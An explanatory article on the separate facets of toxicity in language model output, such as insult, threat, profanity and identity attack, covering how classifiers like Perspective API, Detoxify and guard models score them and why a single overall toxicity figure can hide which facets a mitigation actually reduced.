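# Kinds of toxicity in language model outputs, and whether mitigations reduce all of them or only some

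## The kinds of toxicity and how model outputs are tested for them

In research on language models, toxicity means text that insults, threatens or demeans people, or that is simply crude. Language models are trained on enormous collections of web text and learn to reproduce the abuse in it. Researchers usually measure the toxicity of a model's output with a toxicity classifier, a second model that gives a text one or more scores between 0 and 1. They have also designed many mitigations, which are changes to a model's data, training, generation or filtering meant to make its output less toxic. The evidence that a mitigation works is commonly a drop in a single toxicity figure.

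A single toxicity figure could halve because every kind of toxicity fell, or because swearing fell steeply while threats stayed the same. Telling these cases apart requires a separate score for each kind.

### Six kinds of toxic text

A facet is one kind of toxicity that a classifier can score separately. Most of the research takes its facets from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists seven scores, which Jigsaw calls attributes. One is an overall Toxicity score, for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably make someone leave a discussion, and the other six are more specific. The descriptions below closely follow the one-line versions that *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reprints in its appendix. The examples are invented and mild.

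| Facet | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative remarks about a person or group | "You couldn't organise a queue, you halfwit." |
| Threat | A stated intention to hurt a person or group | "Touch my bike again and I'll break your arm." |
| Profanity | Swear words and other obscene language | "Where did I put the damn keys?" |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful remarks aimed at someone because of a group they belong to | "Foreigners like you are ruining this town." |
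| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts or body parts, and other lewd content | "They undressed and had sex on the kitchen floor." |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful language | "You are worthless vermin and I hope you suffer." |

Unlike the other categories, severe toxicity is defined by the degree of hostility, not by subject matter. Jigsaw designed the severe toxicity score to be less sensitive to cheerful swearing than the overall toxicity score is.

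The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The facets will probably remain in use after that. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of language models used as raters, adapts the definitions of identity attack, insult, profanity and threat into scoring instructions for those models.

A text can easily show one facet of toxicity and hardly any other. "Kindly return the money by Friday, or I shall be obliged to break your fingers" is a politely worded threat. "Holy shit, you passed, I'm so proud of you" contains profanity but no ill will. "People of that religion are pleasant enough, but nobody should let them teach children" attacks a group without a slur, a swear word or any suggestion of violence. A leaflet on contraception is sexually explicit but offends few people. A mitigation that removed every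 swear word from a model's output would change only the congratulatory message and leave the threat, the attack on a religious group and the leaflet untouched.

Researchers who build hate speech detectors have had to distinguish hate from profanity for years. Hate speech is close to what Perspective API calls an identity attack. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for these detectors, tests hateful and non-hateful uses of profanity separately. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) counts 140 sentences in the hateful group and 100 in the non-hateful one, which typically show someone swearing about their day. HateCheck includes the non-hateful group because detectors tend to flag harmless swearing as hateful. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) explains that hate speech and bullying often contain profanity, so classifiers trained on examples of them come to rely on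 it, even though people also swear for emphasis in friendly conversation.

The boundaries of the threat category are also unclear. *HateCheck* separately tests threats phrased as normative statements, which roughly claim that a group ought to be harmed without promising that the speaker will do it. One person interviewed for the project called such statements extremely hateful but legally acceptable. Perspective API's definition of a threat mentions an intention, so these statements could count as threats, identity attacks or both.

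A text often contains more than one kind of toxicity. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten annotators mark every category that applied to each of 15,063 texts, a mixture of user prompts and model responses, and kept the labels that a majority chose. That left 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 per text. Their 15 categories come from an OpenAI usage policy and cover much more than offensive language, including fraud and illegal activity, so the ratio does not apply to the six facets above. Their criticism of existing tests still applies. If a test records only the most obvious category of each text, it penalizes a detector for correctly naming a second one.

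### Why the facets matter separately

Different groups of people tend to face different kinds of online abuse. PBS reported that, in a Pew survey of internet users, men were more likely to face name-calling and attempts to embarrass them, while young women were particularly exposed to sexual harassment and stalking. A later Pew survey asked people who had been harassed online about their most recent experience. More than half of those experiences involved offensive names, and about a fifth of targets aged 18 to 29 said theirs involved physical threats. Pew Research Center's *Characterizing people's most recent online harassment experience* (2021) reports more distress among people who had faced the more severe forms, and Pew also found that women were three times as likely as men to call the latest incident extremely upsetting. These surveys cover abuse by people, so they are only indirect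 evidence about model outputs, but they make it hard to defend a measure that treats removing a threat and removing a rude name as equal improvements.

Different kinds of toxicity also call for different remedies. A company that offers a writing assistant might allow swearing in fiction, limit sexual content to adults, and refuse to produce a threat against a named person. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* makes a similar point about moderation, where removing everything that contains offensive language may be undesirable because so much ordinary conversation contains it. A company with these aims learns little from hearing that overall toxicity fell by half. If the reduction was mostly in swearing in short stories, the mitigation has restricted what users can write without protecting anyone.

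### From prompt to score

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given some opening text, called the prompt, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The text added after the prompt is called the continuation. Because each draw is partly random, the same prompt can lead to a harmless continuation on one run and a toxic one on the next, so testers have to sample repeatedly to learn what a model is liable to write.

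The standard prompts for testing toxicity come from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored individual sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, since a random sample would have contained very little toxic text. They then split each sentence in two and kept the first half as a prompt, which gave about 100,000 prompts averaging 12 tokens. Roughly 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, with an overall toxicity score of at least 0.5, and 77,000 are not. Toxicity tends to appear in only one half of a sentence, so many of the non-toxic prompts come from sentences whose second half is toxic.

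The overall score governed this selection, and nothing in the procedure guarantees a fair supply of threats or identity attacks. The prompts lean towards swearing: Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a prompt's toxicity and the profanity in it, against 0.10 for mentions of a minority group. (A mention is not an attack, of course, so the comparison is loose.)

In the full test, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the classifier scores each one. Researchers then summarize the scores in two main ways.

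One measure is the share of texts that score above a threshold, usually 0.5, and so count as showing a facet of toxicity. This share is easy to understand, but it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. A continuation at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99, and a mitigation that lowers a text's score from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the share.

The other summary is the expected maximum score. For each prompt, the tester takes the highest of the 25 scores, then averages these maxima over all prompts. If the worst continuation of one prompt scores 0.9 and the worst of another scores 0.3, the expected maximum over the two is 0.6. This measures how toxic the worst continuation of a prompt tends to be, but it ignores the other 24. When the tester uses only the overall score, swearing that scores 0.95 will therefore hide a threat that scored 0.7 on the same prompt.

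Gehman and colleagues reported the expected maximum alongside the proportion of prompts that yield at least one toxic continuation in 25. For GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the expected maximum was 0.51 and the proportion 48% on prompts that were not toxic. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. In a more recent use of the test, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) ran the same model with one continuation per prompt and found that about 4.2% of continuations were toxic when the prompt was not. This is consistent with the earlier 48%, because a prompt is much more likely to yield at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts than in one.

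The difference matters when someone compares facets. In a simplified example, every continuation independently has a 20% chance of containing profanity and a 1% chance of containing a threat. The chance of at least one case in 25 continuations is then 99.6% for profanity and 22% for threats. If a mitigation halves both per-continuation risks, the once-in-25 figure drops to 12% for threats but only to 93% for profanity. A reader of the once-in-25 figures would wrongly conclude that the mitigation had barely reduced profanity.

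### What most studies report

The classifier returns a score for each facet, so a study could compute either summary for all of them, but most do not. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They describe the general practice as keeping the overall Toxicity score, applying a threshold to it and discarding the other scores, but they give no count of the papers that do this. Gehman and colleagues' main results also use only the overall score. Surana and colleagues collected scores for severe toxicity and identity attack as well, but based their analysis on overall toxicity.

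Some papers measure kinds of toxicity separately. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.5 to each of six attributes, but it did so on 10,845 Reddit comments rather than model output. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven open models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Their main table gives only overall toxicity, but they also charted the separate kinds and found that threats and identity attacks were rarer than insults and profanity.

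For GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, there are exact figures. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,225 prompts from which each of five early models had produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Before any mitigation, 61.1% of GPT2-XL's continuations counted as toxic overall. Profanity appeared in 53.5%, sexually explicit language in 36.1%, identity attacks in 18.2% and threats in 16.2%. (Insult was not among the attributes they scored.)

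With those proportions, an overall figure could be very misleading. Out of 1,000 such continuations, 611 would be toxic and 162 would contain a threat. If every threat is also counted as toxic, a hypothetical mitigation that cleaned up 306 toxic continuations but no threats would halve the overall rate, from 61.1% to 30.5%. All 162 threats would remain, and their share of the toxic output would rise from about a quarter to more than half.

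## How a classifier gives one sentence several scores

Figures such as the 16.2% of GPT2-XL's continuations that contained a threat depend on a classifier that can score one text for several facets at once. It learns to do this from comments that people have labelled. For example, the invented comment "Move your damn car, you moron, or I'll break your nose" contains an insult, a threat and a mild swear word.

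### From raters' answers to training targets

One of Jigsaw's public datasets consists of comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. Crowd workers labelled nearly 2 million of them. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), each rater chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and also answered questions about particular kinds of toxicity. A rater could mark a comment as more than one kind, such as both an insult and a threat. Most comments went to between 3 and 10 raters, from a pool of almost 9,000, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

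Suppose ten raters read the comment about the car. Four call it very toxic, five call it toxic and one finds it hard to say. Nine mark it as an insult and eight as a threat. Only four mark profanity, because the other six don't regard "damn" as swearing. The dataset stores each answer as the fraction of raters who gave it, as TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the data explains. The comment therefore gets 0.9 for insult, 0.8 for threat and 0.4 for profanity, and those fractions become the targets that the classifier trains on. (The dataset's own name for the last label is "obscene".)

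An older Jigsaw dataset of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages has cruder labels. According to TensorFlow, each label is 1 if a majority of raters chose the facet and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the car comment would be labeled 1 for insult and threat and 0 for profanity. A comment that six out of ten raters considered threatening would get the same threat label as one that all ten considered threatening.

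Using the fraction of raters who chose a label preserves their disagreement, but the fraction depends on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that, other factors being equal, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic. Participants who regularly saw others targeted had 0.78 times the odds, possibly because they had become desensitized. Raters who agreed that a comment was toxic could still disagree about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult, which is a particular problem for scores by facet. With only five raters, one person's change of mind moves a target by 0.2.

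The raters saw each news comment without the comment it replied to. Language model tests leave out similar context when the classifier scores a continuation without its prompt. A continuation such as "And every one of them deserves it" is hard to judge without knowing what "them" and "it" refer to.

### One encoder, several outputs

A typical classifier of this kind has two parts. The first, called the encoder, is a neural network that turns the text into a list of numbers, *h*. All the facets share it. The second part is much smaller and has a separate piece for each facet *k*, made up of a list of weights *w*ₖ and an offset *b*ₖ. The score for facet *k* is

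scoreₖ = σ(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means that the program multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ, then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, large positive totals give scores close to 1, and large negative totals give scores close to 0.

Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers for each text. For the car comment, suppose there are just two, *h* = (2, 1), and that the classifier has these weights:

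| Facet | Weights | Offset | Total | Score | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1.0 and 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| Threat | 0.2 and 2.0 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| Profanity | 0.5 and −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The insult total, for example, is 1.0 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 = 2.0.

The three scores add up to about 2.01. They need not add up to 1, because each is for a separate yes-or-no question. Classifiers that must choose a single label use a different function, the softmax, which divides a total of 1 among the options. Applied to the same three totals, it would give 0.69 for insult, 0.25 for threat and 0.06 for profanity. The threat score would fall below the usual threshold of 0.5 only because the comment was also insulting.

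Training adjusts the weights and the encoder to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the raters' shares. If *t*ₖ is the share for facet *k*, the loss for one text is

*L* = − Σₖ [ *t*ₖ ln(scoreₖ) + (1 − *t*ₖ) ln(1 − scoreₖ) ]

The sum has one term for each facet. For the car comment, the terms are 0.33 for insult, 0.51 for threat and 0.67 for profanity, which add up to 1.51. The profanity term is the largest, even though its score is almost exactly right, because the raters were split. Each term is smallest when the score equals the raters' share, so no classifier could get the total for this comment below 1.50.

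The size of each correction is easier to see from the slope of the loss with respect to the total inside the sigmoid, which is scoreₖ − *t*ₖ. The slope is −0.02 for insult, −0.07 for threat and nearly zero for profanity, so training on this comment mainly raises the threat score. Training changes the threat weights, but it also changes the shared encoder, which is one reason scores for different facets can move together.

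Overall toxicity is a separate output with its own weights, not the average or maximum of the other scores, so a text can score 0.8 for threat and 0.4 for toxicity. A politely worded threat might score this way. A study that selected toxic continuations by their overall score and then counted the threats among them would miss that threat.

### How Jigsaw built Perspective API

Jigsaw has described several versions of its classifier. The documentation of the *perspective package*, which connects the programming language R to the service, contains an older description. In that version, the toxicity score came from a convolutional neural network, which detects informative patterns in short runs of words. The severe toxicity score came from the same kind of network trained on different examples, which suggests that each attribute had its own model. Only those two attributes were ready for general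 use. The scores for insult, threat, profanity, identity attack and sexually explicit language were experimental, and Jigsaw had trained them on less data and tested them less thoroughly.

Most of these attributes soon moved into production. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) lists insult, threat, profanity and identity attack among the production attributes, but not sexually explicit language.

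The next documented design began with a large multilingual model, which *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022) describes as based on BERT, a Google language model that reads text but isn't designed to write it. Jigsaw distilled this model into a smaller convolutional network for each language. In distillation, a small model is trained to reproduce a large model's outputs, so that it can run faster while keeping most of the accuracy.

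Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, then replaced the separate networks with a single multilingual model. Most language models split text into words and word fragments from a fixed list, which breaks unusual spellings such as "m0r0n" into unhelpful pieces. The new model starts from individual bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It scores blocks of one to four bytes around each position and blends the blocks according to those scores, so it learns how to group characters. The result then goes through the encoder. A small layer turns the encoder's output at the first position into the *h* of the formula above, and a final layer turns *h* into one number per kind of toxicity.

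In training, the model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of the text came from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and half came from web pages. The model then trained on 38 million labelled records, most of them English. When Lees and colleagues garbled the spelling of test comments, the new model did better than the alternatives at every level of garbling.

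The December 2021 launch covered ten new languages. The existing ones, including English, stayed on their old models, though Jigsaw planned to move them over later. English detoxification studies from about that time therefore probably used scores from the earlier design. Lees and colleagues' main experiments measured how well the model recognized toxicity in general, so they don't show whether it recognized threats as well as insults.

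The attributes available also depend on the language. garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, has a detector for each Perspective attribute and lists the languages each one covers. Six of the seven main attributes work in 18 languages, but the one for sexually explicit language works only in English. Perspective also has experimental attributes, such as flirtation, and a group trained on comments that New York Times moderators had reviewed. That group includes spam, incoherence, attacks on an article's author, and "obscene", which covers vulgar language such as cursing. English swearing can therefore get two scores, from models trained on different data.

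The severe toxicity score is less sensitive to mild swearing because of its training labels. According to the older documentation, the model learned to recognize comments that crowd workers had considered "very toxic". Few people would put "Holy shit, you passed" in that group, so little in the training data would teach the model to give a high score for a swear word alone. The overall toxicity score, however, was above 0.9 for 61% of the real examples of harmless swearing that Surge AI, a data-labelling company, ran through Perspective API, and for 87% of its examples of toxic swearing. In a collection with equal numbers of both, about 41% of the texts scoring above 0.9 would be harmless, although Surge AI chose the examples itself.

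### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's toxicity score represents the share of people who would perceive a text as toxic, not how bad the text is. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user asking about another classifier, explains that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognizes could therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

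A score of 0.8 may not mean that 8 out of 10 readers would call a comment toxic, even though the training targets are fractions of raters. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council, a conference organizer, describe classifiers trained without any correction for bias. One of them gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82, though surely fewer than eight in ten readers would object to that announcement. The classifier had learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity because those names appeared mostly in toxic comments in its training data. To correct this, Jigsaw added harmless text from Wikipedia to the training data.

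A more general difficulty comes from how Jigsaw adjusts the scores after training. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it normalises them against a collection in which half the texts are toxic. Real collections are rarely so evenly split, and the difference can be large.

Suppose the adjustment works perfectly, so that 70 of every 100 texts scoring 0.7 in the balanced collection are toxic. The odds that such a text is toxic are then 7 to 3. In a collection where one text in 20 is toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19. If toxic texts look much the same in both collections, and so do harmless ones, multiplying the two ratios gives 7 to 57, so only about 11% of the texts that score 0.7 in the second collection are toxic. A score of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged. A text in this collection would have to score above 0.95 to be more likely toxic than not.

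Scores overstate the probability more for rare facets. If Jigsaw normalised the threat score in the same way, and one text in 100 contains a threat, only about 2% of the texts scoring 0.7 for threat would contain one. A study that applies a threshold of 0.5 to every facet therefore tests some facets more strictly than others.

This also affects before-and-after comparisons. For example, a classifier might flag 80% of real threats and, by mistake, 1% of other texts. If a mitigation cuts the share of continuations with threats from 10% to 1%, a 90% relative reduction, the flagged share falls from 8.9% to about 1.8%, a reduction of only 80%. More than half of the texts still flagged are false alarms. A small remaining rate for a rare facet may therefore reflect the classifier's errors more than the model's outputs.

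A high AUC, the accuracy figure developers usually report, doesn't show that a classifier labels text correctly at a given threshold. Borkan and colleagues define the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Lees and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.974 for Perspective API's existing English model and 0.977 for the new one. Park and Rudzicz considered AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 sufficient reason to rely on the service to classify text. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, yet at a threshold of 0.5 no text would count as toxic any more.

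The same score can also mean different things in different languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Törnberg and Giordano found that German text received much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, and that this held across several translations. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive word that scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The limit doesn't affect continuations of 20 tokens, but an assistant's reply often runs to several paragraphs, and a threat past the limit would not change the score.

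The scores are still useful for comparisons. If the same version of the classifier scores the outputs of two similar models on the same prompts, a large difference in scores probably reflects a real difference in what the models write. Readers go wrong when they treat a single score as a probability or compare the rate of one facet with that of another.

### Definitions one sentence long

Even perfect calibration would not establish what a score measures. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw defines each attribute in a single sentence and doesn't say how the attributes differ, how they relate to overall toxicity, or whether the list is complete.

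"Foreigners like you are ruining this town" is an identity attack, but it also fits the definition of an insult, which includes negative remarks about a group. If a mitigation reduced both scores for sentences like this one, a table of results would show the same improvement twice.

The insult and threat attributes describe what a comment contains, but the definition of overall toxicity also depends on whether the comment drives people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxic comments reliably have this effect. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. They also found that Jigsaw's instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either rudeness or this effect, although the public definition requires both.

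The criticism is mostly fair, but Jigsaw did explain one relation, that severe toxicity is the upper end of the toxicity scale in the training data. Jigsaw also wrote separate annotation guidelines for the other attributes, according to the *perspective package* documentation, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the annotation scheme is partly public. They add that Perspective API's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors could have the same faults without outsiders knowing.

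Vague definitions matter least for profanity, because most people can recognize profane words. They matter more for identity attack, which researchers often use as a substitute for hate speech. A lower identity attack score means that a model produced less text resembling what raters had marked as identity attacks. Hate speech may not have fallen by as much, because we can't tell from a one-sentence definition how closely the two categories match.

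### What can replace Perspective API

The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw attributes the closure to reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It accepted requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026 and isn't helping users move to another service, so researchers who want scores by facet have to choose a replacement themselves.

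The closest substitute is Detoxify, a set of free classifiers from Unitary, a content moderation company. Its developers explain in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that Jigsaw had run three public competitions to build toxicity classifiers, but nobody had released the trained models, so Unitary borrowed ideas from the best entries and trained its own. Detoxify therefore has nearly the same labels as Perspective API. The version trained on the news comments has a sexually explicit label, which the version trained on the Wikipedia comments lacks.

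Detoxify also has many of the same weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues note that it covers only seven languages. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". But anyone can download it and keep a copy, so a researcher could exactly repeat a 2026 study ten years later.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that returns a score for each of 13 categories. The categories cover a wider range of harms, including self-harm and instructions for crime, but they divide abusive language differently. Insults belong under harassment, while swearing has no category. Threats fall into one of two categories, depending on whether the text attacks someone for belonging to a protected group.

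Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to check text against a written policy. ShieldGemma takes the text and a rule, such as a ban on harassment, as input and predicts a yes or no answer to "does this break the rule?" A program turns the model's raw values for the two answers into a score, σ(*z*_yes − *z*_no), using the same sigmoid as before. The definition of the facet is now part of the input, so a tester who wants six facets can write six rules and run the model six times.

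The table shows where each facet ends up. The last column uses ShieldGemma's standard rules.

| Facet | Perspective API | Detoxify | OpenAI's endpoint | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Own score | Own score | Part of harassment | Part of harassment |
| Threat | Own score | Own score | Split between harassment and hate | Part of harassment |
| Profanity | Own score | Own score, called "obscene" | No category | No category |
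| Identity attack | Own score | Own score | Hate | Hate speech |
| Sexually explicit | Own score, English only | Own score in some versions | Sexual | Sexually explicit |
| Severe toxicity | Own score | Own score | No category | No category |

A study's conclusion can depend on which classifier it uses. A mitigation that only stopped a model from swearing would greatly improve Detoxify's obscenity score but barely change the scores from OpenAI's endpoint. Detoxify scores threats and insults separately, so it would clearly show that a mitigation had removed threats but not insults. ShieldGemma's standard rules would cover both with a single harassment score, which would hide the difference.

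A guard model with custom rules is the most flexible option, and the only one of these that would let a tester exclude friendly swearing from the definition of profanity. Hartmann and colleagues caution that whoever writes the rule now decides what counts as toxic, and that researchers track changes to such rules no more carefully than they tracked changes to classifiers. Two studies could both report a fall in "threats" while using different definitions. Where the written definition is ambiguous, the model's answers may also depend on the concept of a threat it already has, so a tester would still need to check them against human labels.

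Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version that can be checked later and a clear definition of what it measures. Until one exists, they recommend human labels where possible, or downloadable classifiers with a recorded version. They ask researchers who use language models as judges to publish the instructions and settings. They have also saved Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers who switch to Detoxify can score the same texts and measure how much the results differ, even after Perspective API has shut down.

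## Why one prompt raises several scores together

Prompts that lead a language model to swear often lead it to insult people as well, so several scores rise at once. If all the scores moved by the same proportion, the overall toxicity score would be enough to judge a mitigation, because a fall in it would mean every kind of toxicity had fallen.

Some evidence seems to support relying on a single toxicity score. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), Lasser, Herderich and colleagues used Perspective API to score about 1.15 million tweets from German political discussions for toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack. Correlations between pairs of attributes ranged from 0.56 to 0.96, with a median of 0.85, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The five scores also loaded on one factor, meaning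 a single hidden quantity could account for most of what they had in common, so the researchers averaged them into one toxicity score.

Lasser and colleagues left out threat and chose the five attributes closest in meaning to hate speech, which made high correlations more likely. Two of the five, toxicity and severe toxicity, are also general scores, and seven of the ten possible pairs include at least one of them.

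*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective API gives German text inflated toxicity scores, so the language is another reason for caution. Adding the same amount to every tweet's score would leave the correlations unchanged. But if the errors were larger for some tweets than others, and affected several attributes at once, the correlations would be too high.

Scores can rise together for at least four reasons. The definitions of the facets overlap, and some words signal several facets. Classifiers often use one encoder for every facet, trained on comments whose labels occur together. A language model also tends to continue the tone and subject of its prompt. High scores for both threat and profanity may therefore mean that a text contains a threat and a swear word, or only that the classifier separates the two poorly.

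### Overlapping definitions

Perspective API's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, and nearly every insult is rude. A prompt that elicits insults would therefore raise both the insult and toxicity scores, even if the classifier were perfect.

The facets of toxicity often overlap in the human labels on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, before any classifier is involved. In *Toxic Comment Classification*, Speidell counted the labels on 159,571 of these comments. About 10% had at least one label, and 39% of those had only one.

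| Label | Comments | Also toxic | Also insult | Also profanity | Also threat | Also identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 7,877 | 93% | – | 78% | 3.9% | 15% |
| Profanity | 8,449 | 94% | 73% | – | 3.6% | 12% |
| Threat | 478 | 94% | 64% | 63% | – | 21% |
| Identity attack | 1,405 | 93% | 83% | 73% | 7.0% | – |

The figures in the "also toxic" column are probably high because of the definitions. They are below 100% because 931 comments had a more specific label without being labelled toxic, and 29 of those were threats.

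Definitions explain less of the overlap between insults and profanity. People can insult someone without swearing, yet 78% of the insulting comments were also profane. Much of this overlap is real joint toxicity, meaning the text itself contains both kinds.

Threats also tend to come with other kinds of abuse. About 64% of them were also insults, compared with 5% of all comments, so a moderator who deleted every insulting comment would remove most of the threats. Deleting every threat would hardly reduce the number of insults, because fewer than 4% of insults were threats.

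A correlation can understate this kind of overlap when one label is rare. Speidell's counts give a correlation of 0.74 between insult and profanity but only 0.15 between insult and threat. Threats are so uncommon that the second figure would be just 0.24 even if every threat were also an insult. Speidell concluded from the correlations that identity attacks overlapped little with the other labels, although 83% of identity attacks were also insults.

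Some surveys collect labels in a way that increases their overlap. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants chose categories such as insult or threat only after rating a comment at least slightly toxic. In *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (Dacon, Shomer and colleagues, 2022), annotators could skip the specific labels if they considered a comment non-toxic. With either procedure, a rater who doesn't consider a polite threat toxic doesn't label it a threat.

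### Words that signal several facets

An ethnic slur is vulgar and insulting, and it attacks a group. One word can therefore raise three scores.

Dacon and colleagues published scores from Detoxify, the free set of classifiers, for a few short sentences about LGBTQIA+ people. One sentence, which applies a slur to gay people, scored 0.88 for obscenity, 0.95 for insult and 0.78 for identity attack. Another, "bisexuals are confused", contains no slur and scored 0.27, 0.67 and 0.83, in the same order. The identity attack scores are similar, but the sentence with the slur scored much higher for obscenity and insult. The sentences differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough comparison.

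Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran a better-controlled test of how much one word affects a score. They inserted the names of seven groups in turn into 333 sentence templates from HateCheck, which produced 2,331 sentences. Perspective API's identity attack score tended to be higher when a sentence named gay people, Black people or Muslims than when an otherwise identical sentence named women or disabled people.

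Simple classifiers can depend even more heavily on single words. Dhakal and Kedia (2019), two Stanford students, trained a neural network on the Wikipedia comments. It classified a sentence about "Moby Dick" as severely toxic, and it almost always detected a threat in comments with words such as "kill", "stop" or "destroy". Such a classifier could easily give the comment "Stop, you idiot, you'll destroy the article" a high threat score as well as a high insult score, even though it contains no threat.

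### One encoder and labels that occur together

If one number in a shared encoder's output represents general hostility, it helps the classifier predict both insult and profanity, because most insults in the Wikipedia data are also profane. Training can give that number a large weight in the insult, profanity and threat scores.

A classifier can learn how two facets differ only from comments that have one label but not the other. Few threats fit that description. The nearly 160,000 comments included 478 threats, of which 177 contained no profanity and 171 contained no insult. The threat label was hard to learn even for Speidell's simplest classifier, which works from word frequencies and has no shared encoder. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.75 for profanity and 0.21 for threats.

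Detoxify's obscenity score of 0.27 for "bisexuals are confused" could result from this kind of training, because the sentence contains no crude word. The classifier's threat labels also overlap heavily with its other labels. When Dacon and colleagues ran it on 9,930 Reddit comments, it flagged 28 as threats. It also flagged all 28 as toxic, 82% as obscene, 89% as insults and 96% as identity attacks. Human raters labeled 94% of the Wikipedia threats as toxic, 63% as obscene, 64% as insults and 21% as identity attacks.

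The difference probably reflects the sample as well as the classifier. The Reddit comments were all about LGBTQIA+ people, and Detoxify flagged 45% of the comments as identity attacks, so threats in that collection were likely to be identity attacks too. There were also only 28 threats, so one comment changes a percentage by almost four points.

The evidence that sharing an encoder makes the scores move together is indirect. A more direct test would be to train a separate classifier for each facet on the same comments and check whether the correlations fell. They probably wouldn't fall as low as the correlations in the human labels, because a classifier that learns about threats from comments full of insults may treat insults as a sign of a threat, even with its own encoder.

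### A prompt's tone and subject

The other causes concern how people and classifiers label a text, but a language model can also write text that is toxic in several ways, because it predicts each token from the ones before it. In the web pages it learns from, a sentence that begins with an angry, vulgar remark often continues in the same way, so the model gives angry and vulgar words a higher probability after such a prompt.

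When Zhang and colleagues read a sample of toxic outputs from their seven models, they found that the continuation often repeated the kinds of toxicity in the prompt, such as profanity or sexual content. The severity of the output, and whether it targeted anyone in particular, didn't consistently match the prompt. They chose the sample arbitrarily from outputs that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity, so it doesn't show how often models repeat a prompt's kinds of toxicity.

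Scores for whole sets of prompts suggest that the effect is large. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, the reported probability of toxicity was about 99% on toxic prompts and 20% on non-toxic ones. Zhang and colleagues call this figure an average score, but 99% is higher than their expected maximum of 0.84, so it is more likely to be the share of toxic outputs. The versions trained to follow instructions produced toxic text less often after both kinds of prompt.

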